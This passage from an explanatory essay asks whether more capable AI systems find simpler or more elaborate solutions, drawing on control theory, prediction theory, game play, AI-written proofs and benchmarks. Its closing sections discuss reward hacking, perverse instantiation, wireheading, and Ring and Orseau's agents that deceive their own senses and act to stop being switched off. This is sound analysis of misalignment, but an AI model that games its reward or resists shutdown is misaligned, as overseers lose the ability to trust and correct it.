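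Suppose σ is 5 and k is 0.2. If both controllers follow linear rules, their average cost is at least about 0.96. In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The second controller then only has to tell 5 from −5, which it can almost always do despite the noise. The shifts add about 0.40 to the average cost and the guessing errors add almost nothing, so the total is less than half that of any linear policy.

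The difference comes from how well the controllers can communicate. The first controller's shift is also a message to the second, and a number that can only be 5 or −5 is easy to identify despite noise. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) notes that linear rules become optimal again if the two controllers have a fast and perfectly reliable channel between them. Better communication can therefore make the controllers' best behaviour simpler.

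Grover and Sahai (2010) show in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that, in two variants of Witsenhausen's problem, rules that move each number to one of a set of fixed points can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. These staircase-like rules also stay within a constant factor of the optimum.

The exact best policy is harder to describe. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) reports an earlier proof that the first controller's best rule always sends a larger number to a larger number, so it cannot be a staircase with flat steps. The same proof rules out every other rule made of separate straight pieces. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) found the exact values of k and σ at which the best policy stops being linear. The best policy has an explicit linear formula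 on one side of this boundary, but on the other side no best rule for the first controller meets a technical condition called "tameness", so none can be written as a finite formula built from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. A tiny change in the cost of a shift can move the problem across this boundary.

The best policy is complex in the sense that people can't write it down in familiar terms, but its description complexity isn't high, because a short program could search for a policy as close to it as anyone liked. An agent would gain much more by replacing a poor linear rule with a good staircase than by perfecting the staircase, just as the parcel worker gained most from the first half-bit.

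### When a longer memory doesn't help

An opponent can also limit how much complexity is worth having. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson studied a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They proved that if one player reacts only to the previous round, the other gains nothing from remembering more than that.

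This is because the forgetful player can't respond to anything before the last round. Each player either cooperated or defected in that round, so it had four possible outcomes. The long-run score depends only on how often the player with the longer memory cooperates after each outcome. A player who remembered only one round could cooperate at random with the same frequencies and get the same average score. A superintelligent system that remembered a million rounds would therefore have no advantage against the forgetful player over the best player with a one-round memory.

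The result depends on the opponent having a short memory and a fixed strategy, and on the same game continuing indefinitely. Suppose instead that an opponent shows heads, heads, tails, tails over and over, and a player wins by matching each choice. A player who remembers only the last round can't win every time, because heads is sometimes followed by heads and sometimes by tails, but a player who remembers the last two rounds can. A player who doesn't yet know the opponent's strategy may also need a long memory to work it out, even if the best reply is very simple.

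### Why a powerful predictor has to be complex

That last case separates the complexity of behaviour from the complexity of the mind behind it. Lai and Gershman make a related distinction between the bits in a policy, the data an agent needs to learn it, and the computation needed to carry it out. An agent that simulates the future before each move does more computation than one that acts from habit, but both may make the same moves.

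In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked how complex a mind has to be to predict well. He considered endless sequences of zeros and ones, each produced by some computer program. A predictor is another program, which reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a description complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits, even if it has unlimited time and data.

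For any given predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every digit. A program runs the predictor, writes the opposite of its guess for the first digit, and does the same for every later digit. This program consists of the predictor and a few extra lines to reverse its guesses. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the extra lines take 50, a program of at most 1,050 bits generates a sequence that the predictor can never learn. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to a million bits must therefore be almost a million bits long itself.

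Legg also shows that a predictor doesn't need to be much longer than this. It can store the number of programs of up to n bits that run forever, and run all the programs in parallel until that many have produced enough digits. It then copies the next digit from the first program whose output matches all the digits seen so far. This predictor needs about n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus some fixed code. If n is a million, the logarithmic term adds about 40 bits. AIXI's short rule doesn't contradict the theorem, because no computer can run that rule.

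The theorem extends to agents that act, since an agent has to predict which of its actions will bring rewards. But it applies only to agents that can cope with every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences designed to defeat them. Simple predictors can still learn many complex sequences. If someone tosses a coin a million times and then repeats the results for ever, the sequence takes about a million bits to describe, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it.

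Legg's own paper shows a more serious limit on the theorem. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than about 2ⁿ steps to compute. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor, and a real agent may never encounter one.

This predictor is short, but it needs a huge amount of computation. After n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which comes to about 5 × 10³⁰ steps after only 50 digits. Legg's argument also works for measures of complexity that count computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. A fast and powerful predictor therefore has to be complex on such a measure. In practice, an agent that has to answer quickly needs to store knowledge that an agent with more time could work out again each time, as Ngo's superintelligent system does when it keeps its chemistry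 as well as its physics.

Legg also concludes that beyond some level, probably around n = 1,000, mathematicians working in a given formal system can't prove that any particular predictor has this power, even though such predictors exist. Developers would have to find them by experiment.

### Why a general agent needs a model of the world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove, without assuming an adversary, that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. This world model gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

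They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities must stay the same over time. The agent receives a goal, which may be a chain of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several chains. For every such goal, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate any of the world's probabilities, P, with an error of at most

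√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose P is 30% and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one. The error is at most about 7 percentage points if the agent can handle chains of 101 sub-goals, and about 0.7 points if it can handle chains of 10,001. An agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best one on chains of 10,001 sub-goals would still reveal P to within about 2 points.

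The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a lever might sometimes turn on a light. The agent will pull it 20 times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: the light comes on at most r times, or more than r times. A good agent chooses "more than r" when r is very small and switches to "at most r" as r increases. If a perfect agent switches when r reaches 6, the chance of the light coming on must be between about 28% and 33%. The same method works for every action in every state, so the agent's choices contain a complete model of the world, whether or not anyone designed the agent to have one.

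An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a detailed model of its environment. To turn on a light in one step, for example, it has to know which lever is most likely to work, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind don't reveal the probabilities. An agent also doesn't have to know about very rare events if it is imperfect or its chains of goals are short. It needs a detailed model to pursue long chains of goals well.

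The test used a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, which has up to 2,000 probabilities to learn. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer chains.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that choose partly at random, as long as they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. It also holds when the agent can't see exactly which state it is in.

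Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. An agent can bet either that the light will come on r times in a row or that it will stay off s times in a row. If the chance of the light coming on is 30%, a perfect agent would rather bet on it staying off three times in a row (34%) than on it coming on once (30%), but would rather bet on it coming on once than on it staying off four times in a row (24%). An observer can infer from those two choices that the chance is between about 28% and 32%.

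These goals are close to being questions about probabilities, which makes the theorem less surprising than it sounds. Cifuentes points out that in the new proof an agent can succeed by moving at random after its first choice, so it needs its knowledge only to decide which bet to take. The goals also refer to the real state of the world, so an agent might achieve one without being able to tell. If its goals concerned only what it could observe, and every state looked the same, it wouldn't need to know the probabilities.

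Richens and colleagues also caution that the theorem shows only that an agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The policy covers every goal the agent might receive, and the agent's behaviour for any one goal can be very simple. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that has to repair a broken machine or find an engineer. If the repair nearly always works, a capable robot may carry out the same few steps at every breakdown, and people who watched it for years would see no sign that it knew where to find an engineer.

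## Do today's most capable AI systems find simpler or more elaborate solutions?

To test whether capability changes an agent's solutions, a researcher would ideally give weaker and stronger systems the same task and reward, and judge every solution by the same measure. Very little of the evidence about real systems comes from such comparisons. Much of it compares AI systems with people, or one system's answer to an easy problem with another's answer to a hard one. Board games come closest, because beginners, champions and computers all play by the same rules.

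### Perfect and superhuman play

A chess tablebase is a database that gives the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. A program builds it backwards, first finding every checkmate, then every position from which one side can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and so on until none are left. In the finished table, the winning side always takes the quickest route to checkmate and the losing side delays it as long as possible. The natural measure of such a win is the number of moves it takes.

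A king and rook can always checkmate a lone king within 16 moves, though beginners often take far longer. With seven pieces on the board, some wins take hundreds of moves, and the longest takes 549 even when both sides play perfectly. Even a grandmaster who plays through that win will see little purpose in most of the moves. Some of these wins wouldn't count in a tournament, where a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

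Better play therefore shortens wins that a weaker player could also have managed, and adds very long wins in positions that a weaker player could not have won. The average length of a player's wins might thus increase with skill, even though the perfect player never takes more moves than necessary.

The 549 moves still have a short description, because a short program builds the whole table. The long win is deep but not complex, like the table of Rubik's cube solutions.

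In 2006, the computer scientists Guid and Bratko compared the strength of human world chess champions. They used the chess program Crafty to evaluate the champions' moves in title matches, and calculated how much worse those moves were, on average, than the ones Crafty preferred. According to ChessBase's *Computers choose*, José Raúl Capablanca had the smallest average error, and the positions in his games were comparatively simple. Guid and Bratko counted a position as complex if Crafty's preferred move kept changing as it searched further ahead, so complexity here measures the computation needed to find a good move.

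Capablanca may have been skilled at steering games towards positions he could handle. But simple positions also leave less room for mistakes, so his low error may result from their simplicity. Guid and Bratko tried to adjust for this. In ChessBase's *Computer analysis of world champions*, a reviewer from Oxford rejected their method as unsound. Others doubted that Crafty, rated no higher than 2620, was strong enough to judge world champions. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes later checks with stronger programs. Even if the ranking is right, one man's style among a small group of extremely strong players is weak evidence for a general rule.

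AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, also seemed to play quietly when it was ahead. It often gave up points that a strong human would have taken, because it chose the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, regardless of the margin. For example, it would choose a quiet move that wins by about two points in 95% of the likely continuations over one that wins by about 20 points in 90%.

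In this case a very capable system did choose a simpler course, but the reason for doing so weakens as play improves. A perfect player would know which moves win, so a complicated winning move would be as certain as a quiet one. AlphaGo also didn't always play quietly. In the second game it made a move so unusual that commentators at first suspected a mistake.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied whether people can learn to understand such moves. They searched AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that seemed to go beyond human chess and that another neural network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried positions that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind.

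So at least some superhuman play is hard to understand only until someone explains it, like the air conditioner in the 10th century. The experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's play is like this, because the researchers selected concepts that were teachable. It also had only four players, and practice may explain part of their improvement.

### A short proof

Mathematics is a good source of newer evidence, because a proof is a plan for getting from known facts to a new one, and a computer can check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which refute a general statement with a single case. Most of the rest are general proofs, and some are long,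 including a 199-page proof that rules out part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis could have failed.

Opinions differ on how original the solutions are. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on the 199-page proof, whose stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. But in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer calls two of the other solutions "deeply creative". Both apply one of Sauer's favourite techniques, but to very different problems. A new combination of familiar tools can thus be surprising without being complex.

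A proof from earlier in 2026 shows how short such a combination can be. It concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {6, 10, 15}. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi had conjectured that if every member of such a set is at least x, then the sum of 1/(n log n) over its members n is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model found the proof in about 80 minutes and wrote it up in another 30.

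The central idea fits in a few lines. A random walk starts at a very large number and repeatedly divides the current number, n, by one of its factors that is a power of a prime. Each such factor has probability log p / log n, where p is the prime. From 12, for example, the walk can divide by 2, 4 or 3. The probabilities are log 2 / log 12 ≈ 28% each for 2 and 4, and log 3 / log 12 ≈ 44% for 3, which add up to 100%.

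Every number the walk visits divides all the earlier ones, so one walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting the different members therefore add up to at most 1. If the walk starts high enough, at a suitably random number, its chance of visiting a large number n is very close to 1/(n log n). Adding these chances gives the conjectured limit.

Terence Tao said that the work revealed a connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes that nobody had described before. He said people had missed it because everyone who tried the problem had taken the same slightly wrong first step. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on Tao's blog What's new, introduces a paper in which Tao and others explain and extend the method. The method also gives a short proof of a related conjecture that Jared Lichtman, another of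 the paper's authors, had proved in 2022 by a longer argument. This is one of the few cases where a proof based on an AI's idea can be compared with a human proof of the same theorem.

The model's raw output was much less elegant than the idea it contained. Lichtman found it poor and thought it took an expert to understand. Human mathematicians then turned it into the short argument that people admire, so they are partly responsible for its simplicity.

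### A very long proof

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one vertical line. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as anyone could hope. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

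*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three sentences. The proof first shows that certain weighted sums over the primes never rise above a given limit on long stretches of the number line. It then shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would push the sums over that limit somewhere. Finally, a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros to the left as well.

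Almost all the difficulty is in the first step. To control the primes up to a number x, the proof links about √x copies of a construction called a theta lift, which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For x = 1,000,000, the chain has about 1,000 links. One general argument covers chains of every length, but it draws on a huge amount of other mathematics.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is an unfinished, 265-page guide for human readers. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms and leaves their proofs to the Lean version. A complete human-readable account would therefore be longer, although nobody yet knows by how much.

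**The computer-checked version** was longer still, at about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, but the proof doesn't need to be that long. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a rewritten version that proves the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, less than 1% of the original. Another edition, written to be readable, has about 300,000 lines. It is about four times as long as the compact one, which is a good reason not to use length to measure how hard a proof is to understand.

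Before the rewrite, volunteers had tried to shrink the original by deleting every line that the final theorems didn't use. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this would have removed only about 8% of the code. The volunteers also found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the proof, while the rest consisted of tools it relied on. Because nearly all of the code was in use, a search for unused lines could not reveal that a different arrangement would do the same job with a small fraction of the code.

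*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first gave the length of a written version as over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was about 60,000. Alpöge had decided that nothing readable was possible and deliberately let the Lean version grow for fun, so its 17 million lines are a poor example of what a very capable system produces when it tries to be economical. The 76,000 lines are a better example, though people also helped to write them.

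We can't conclude from the two proofs that stronger models write longer proofs. The Riemann proof came from a later model, but its problem was also much harder, and a weaker system would have produced no proof at all. A long proof of a very hard theorem is no evidence that a model favors long proofs, just as a 549-move win is no evidence that a perfect chess player favors long games.

### Are AI proofs longer than they need to be?

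*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) takes 96 projects from OpenAI's library of Lean proofs and examines more systematically how much shorter their proofs could have been. It compares these projects with Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, and with projects from two human research efforts. It measures a proof by the number of steps that Lean checks, a kind of description length in a fixed language.

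Much depends on how a proof uses intermediate claims. A mathematician can prove a claim once, give it a name and use it wherever it is needed. If the claim's own proof has p steps and the main proof uses it u times, naming it saves space only when

(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

A ten-step claim used three times easily passes, since 20 is more than 4. A claim used once never passes, because the left side is zero. Such a claim may help a reader, but it makes the proof longer.

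| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per theorem in the median project | 18.5 | 29 | 27 |
| Proofs made longer by their own intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of the available shortening achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Same share, in proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

OpenAI's proofs have a similar number of steps to human research proofs, but they differ more in how they use intermediate claims. Many of their claims don't make the proof shorter, and they repeat arguments that could have been stated once as a named claim. Part of the difference comes from Lean commands that search for a proof automatically and write out long certificates of what they find, which OpenAI's proofs use five times as often as Mathlib's. But a difference remains in proofs that don't use these commands.

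Reusing the author's own claims would shorten most proofs only slightly. Even the best possible reuse could halve the length of at most 2.3% of the proofs in any of the collections. Mathlib is also a demanding standard because its contributors review and shorten proofs before accepting them. The human research sample contains only 11 projects.

Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written news report, describes a much larger gap. It covers a study that compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about 20 times as long. The study attributes this to agents writing out in full what people would split into reusable lemmas. Aryal's step counts include small supporting theorems, so both results could be right if the agents' supporting proofs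 are of ordinary length and their main proofs are very long. Later review and maintenance shortened the human proofs by only a few per cent, so polishing after publication can't explain most of the gap.

Both studies compare AI with people, but Aryal also mentions a comparison over time. In 2021, more than a third of the proofs found by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than Mathlib's. Recent provers often write correct but long proofs. The difference may come from the problems rather than from greater capability, because the 2021 prover worked on theorems that Mathlib had already proved, while newer systems attempt research problems.

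A proof's length also depends on what its readers already know. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. One of OpenAI's papers settles an old question about equations in fractions in 62 pages, but it relies on two other new results from the same release. The 62 pages may be a fair measure of the proof once mathematicians have absorbed those results, but until then anyone who wants to follow it has to read the other papers too.

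*Compression is all you need* (2026) proposes that human mathematics lies within the part of formal mathematics that definitions can compress well. If so, people may expect proofs to be shorter than they usually are, because they have spent centuries working where short proofs are common. An AI system that worked outside that part might find true and useful theorems whose proofs stay long whatever definitions it uses. But the primitive-set proof shows that people haven't found all the short proofs in familiar areas.

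The critics object to how the proofs reach people more than to their length. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and argue that a proof becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it. Readable proofs could still exist even if this objection is right, and in both of the cases above, people and AI systems began to produce clearer versions within days or weeks.

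### Do stronger models write longer programs?

In August 2025, the code-analysis company Sonar published results for five models on more than 4,400 Java programming tasks. The more tests a model passed, the more code it wrote. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the most tests, about 77%, and wrote about 371,000 lines, or 83 per task. OpenCoder-8B, a much smaller model, passed about 60% and wrote about 120,000 lines, or 27 per task.

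This is a direct comparison of weaker and stronger systems, and its line counts favour the view that greater capability leads to more elaborate solutions. But the models came from different developers, who trained them in different ways, and all of them are now old. The extra lines may also be useful. A program that handles empty files and mistyped dates is longer than one that crashes on them, and a line count doesn't distinguish that useful code from padding.

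OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes lines of code changed among its measures of research output. This may be a sensible way to track how much agents do, but the total rises both when agents finish more tasks and when they write more code for each task.

Some of the excess may come from a habit people share of adding things rather than removing them. In 2021, the psychologist Gabrielle Adams and colleagues reported an experiment with a Lego roof that rested on a single block at one corner. People had to make the roof strong enough to hold a brick, and each piece they added cost them ten cents of their payment. The cheapest solution was to remove the block so that the roof sat flat on the structure below. Only 41% of people did this, compared with 61% of people who were told that removing pieces was free.

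Language models show a similar **addition bias**. In 2024, Luca Santagata and Cristiano De Nobili asked several models to turn strings of letters into palindromes. Llama 3.1 added letters rather than removing them about 98% of the time. When asked to balance two Lego towers, GPT-3.5 Turbo added a brick about 76% of the time. A model that learns from human writing could easily pick up this bias. The experiment doesn't show whether the bias is stronger or weaker in more capable models, and the models tested are far weaker than current ones.

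An agent can also learn to remove things if its task rewards doing so. In *Par for the Proof* (2026), an agent based on a frontier model received 60 working Lean proofs and had to shorten them. It cut them from 85,453 tokens (roughly, words and symbols) to 11,356, a reduction of 87%.

The scoring in this experiment also shows why a low token count can mislead. It included both the proof's length and the computation Lean needs to check it. Lean has a command called "grind" that searches for a proof by itself, so "by grind" is sometimes a complete proof in two tokens. The computer then has to find the steps that a longer proof would spell out. If checking the short proof takes three times as much computation as checking the longer original, the short one scores worse.

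### Fewer actions in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the organisation ARC Prize, measures solutions by how many actions they take. The AI system plays simple games without instructions, so it has to work out what its controls do and what the goal is, then reach that goal over a series of levels. ARC Prize counts every command that affects the game, but not the reasoning between commands.

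The test compares this number with a human baseline, which is the second-best result among ten people playing for the first time. The Decoder explains that the score penalises extra actions by squaring the ratio between the two:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)².

If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. A system that doesn't finish the level scores nothing. The baseline is a fairly high standard, since people vary a lot. In one game listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, six players finished all seven levels, one finished only two and another finished none.

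In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but progress since then has been fast. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares this later model's action count with the human baseline on each level it completed. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline to carry out a solution, and ARC Prize says frontier models generally act about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

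Over these months, more capable systems needed fewer actions in the same kind of game. The earlier models mostly failed because they couldn't work out the games, and a system that doesn't understand its controls spends actions on useless experiments. Understanding the game helps as a map would help Simon's ant. The comparison covers only levels that Astra completed, which probably leaves out the ones where it would have taken the most unnecessary actions.

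Other systems use fewer actions by building a model of the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Tycho, which scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026 at a cost of $2,986. Tycho can have a program written to simulate the game, test it against what has happened so far, and use it for planning. Another system, Retrodict, can't take more actions until its guess about the rules reproduces the recorded history. Both replace moves in the game with computation outside it, so their behaviour looks simple by the test's measure, though the process behind it may be very elaborate.

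Anyone could design a system around the public games, so a perfect score on them is weaker evidence of general ability than a perfect score on hidden games would be. The score also heavily rewards short solutions, so we can't infer from it how many actions these systems would take if the number of actions didn't affect the score.

### Does more capability mean more visible reasoning?

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The length of this chain is only a rough measure of the computation they use to find a solution, because models also compute without writing anything down, and some written steps may not contribute to the solution.

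Reasoning usually gets longer as problems get harder, up to a point. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published tests of several models on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. As the researchers added discs, the models reasoned longer, until the puzzles became too hard. Then the models reasoned less, although they had room to continue, and gave wrong answers.

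Short reasoning can therefore mean that a problem is easy for a model or that the model can't solve it. Critics of the experiment also pointed out that the list of moves for a large puzzle can be longer than a model is able to write. Some of the same models could write a program of a few lines that prints the whole list. They could therefore produce a solution with a short description even when they failed to carry out the long one step by step.

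Greater capability has come with longer reasoning in one case and shorter reasoning in another. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct answers. As training went on, the model solved many more competition problems, and its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. That August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did better than its earlier model o3 while writing 50–80% fewer tokens on several kinds of task.

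The length of a model's answers depends partly on details of training that have nothing to do with what a problem requires. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues found one such detail in GRPO, the training method DeepSeek used, which divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the number of tokens in it. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, each token receives a penalty of 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer but only 0.00025 in a 4,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, which can make a model's wrong answers longer. Developers can encourage shorter answers by subtracting reward for every extra token. A change of formula can thus lengthen or shorten a model's answers without making it better or worse at the task.

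Similar incentives may explain much of the other evidence. ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra actions, and the best systems take few. A test that checks only whether a program works doesn't penalise extra lines, and the better models in Sonar's comparison wrote more of them. OpenAI's proofs contain claims that save no space, but the agent in *Par for the Proof* cut most of a proof's length when its score depended on length. A system can also score well on a badly designed measure without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking.

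These comparisons don't show that more capable AI systems generally find simpler solutions or more elaborate ones. They do show that a system can produce a needlessly long solution even when it is able to find a much shorter one, so its first solution is weak evidence of the simplest it could find. A better test would be to have models of different strengths shorten the same proofs, with the same reward and budget. If the stronger models produced shorter proofs, that would be evidence about capability rather than about what each developer chose to reward.

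## Would a superintelligent system take a shortcut instead of doing the task?

Reward hacking is simple in one sense, because it satisfies the wording of a goal with little effort. Suppose a school tells a robot that no litter should be visible in the playground at nine o'clock. The robot can pick up every wrapper or throw a tarpaulin over them all. Removing the litter, as the school intended, would also satisfy the instruction, so the easiest way to satisfy it can't take more effort than the easiest way to remove the litter, and it may take much less.

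Greater capability doesn't determine whether an agent will take the shortcut or do the task. A more capable robot can think of more tricks like the tarpaulin, but it can also pick up litter faster, and the trick saves almost nothing once picking up the litter takes almost no effort.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term **perverse instantiation** for a way of satisfying a final goal that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. For example, if the goal is "make us smile", a superintelligent system might paralyse everyone's facial muscles into permanent smiles. It could know that the programmers meant something else and still do this, because its goal is only to produce smiles. Paralysing eight billion faces would still be an enormous undertaking, and it is a shortcut only compared with making that many people happy enough to smile.

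### Changing the score and stopping there

The easiest shortcut might be for the system to change its own score instead of doing the task. In a 2018 tweet that *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes as tongue-in-cheek, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The name comes from the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero avoids effort wherever he can. If Bach is right, an AI told to make paperclips would set its paperclip counter to the highest possible number and then do nothing, which would make it useless but fairly harmless.

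Researchers call this **wireheading**, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats kept pressing a lever that sent current into electrodes in their brains.

Bach's "theorem" is an informal claim. The word "bother" implies that effort deters the agent, which is true only if the agent has a better use for that effort or loses reward by exerting it. The claim also depends on the agent having nothing left to gain after it hacks its reward.

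*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) treats the idea more formally. It considers four ideal agents based on AIXI, each with a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to show it anything. One agent seeks reward, one tries to reach a goal, one tries to predict its next observation correctly, and one tries to learn as much as it can about its environment.

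The reward seeker programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If r is the average reward it would get from honest work in a world with a box, it starts using the box at the latest when

P(box) > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent may wait until it is 91% sure, because it has less to gain from the box. The formula favors honest work by assuming that it would earn the full reward in a world without a box.

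The goal seeker can be far more eager to use the box. Its goal refers only to what it observes, and success loses half its value with every step of delay. Suppose three observations would satisfy the goal, but producing them in the world takes ten steps. Using the box saves seven steps, which makes success worth 2⁷ = 128 times as much. The agent therefore tries the box as soon as it thinks the chance that the box exists exceeds 1 in 128.

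The predictor also uses the box, to show itself something monotonous that it can always predict. Only the knowledge seeker doesn't use the box constantly, because it can't learn anything from the box that it didn't put there itself.

So three of the four agents cheat, but they may still do other things. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the world alter the agent's program. In their main example, it can turn the reward seeker into a "simpleton" that sets the box to show a reward of 0 forever. The reward then stays at 1 for exactly as long as the original program survives, so the reward seeker does best by acting like an agent that only wants to survive.

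The reward seeker is well placed to protect itself, because it has to falsify only the reward and can still see everything else as it is. The goal seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations of the world, so they can't see danger. The goal seeker might look for a safe place before it switches the box on. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach safety, and any of these could be much harder than hacking a reward.

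Ring and Orseau mostly argue for these results rather than fully proving them, and no real computer could run the agents. But their reasoning about survival is simple enough to apply more widely. An AI that set its own reward to the maximum and sat idle would be no use to its owners, who would probably switch it off within days. If it could foresee this and wanted the reward to last, it would have a reason to keep working or to prevent anyone from switching it off.

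### Wanting a signal and wanting a state of the world

Imagine two cleaning robots with the same planning ability and the same dirt sensor. The first robot's goal is to make the sensor read zero, and the second's is to make the floor clean. Both can work out that taping over the sensor would make it read zero. The first robot does so, while the second mops the floor because it predicts that tape would leave the floor dirty. Similarly, the cube maximizer described in If Anyone Builds It would gain nothing by hacking its reward, because that would produce no cubes.

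Bach's claim is therefore plausible for agents that value a signal, but it fails for agents that value a state of the world. Despite its name, Ring and Orseau's goal seeker counts as the first kind, because its goal is about its own observations.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends building agents like the second robot. Such an agent learns a model of the world and judges each plan by what the model predicts will happen in the world, rather than by the sensor readings it expects. This works only if the model is accurate, but an agent with a bad model has more basic problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. Yampolskiy, however, concludes in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that wireheading remains unsolved for rational, self-improving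 systems above a certain capacity.

A defender of Bach's claim can reply that developers can't directly give an AI a state of the world to value. They train it with a signal, and it isn't obvious why it would come to care about clean floors rather than the signal. The defender can add that an AI that understood "clean" well enough to refuse the tape would also understand what its developers wanted, so there would be little to fear from it.

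The second part of this reply is weak. The robot refuses the tape because of what it wants. It could understand its developers perfectly and still want a floor so clean that nobody may walk on it. Valuing a state of the world protects an agent against wireheading but not against perverse instantiation.

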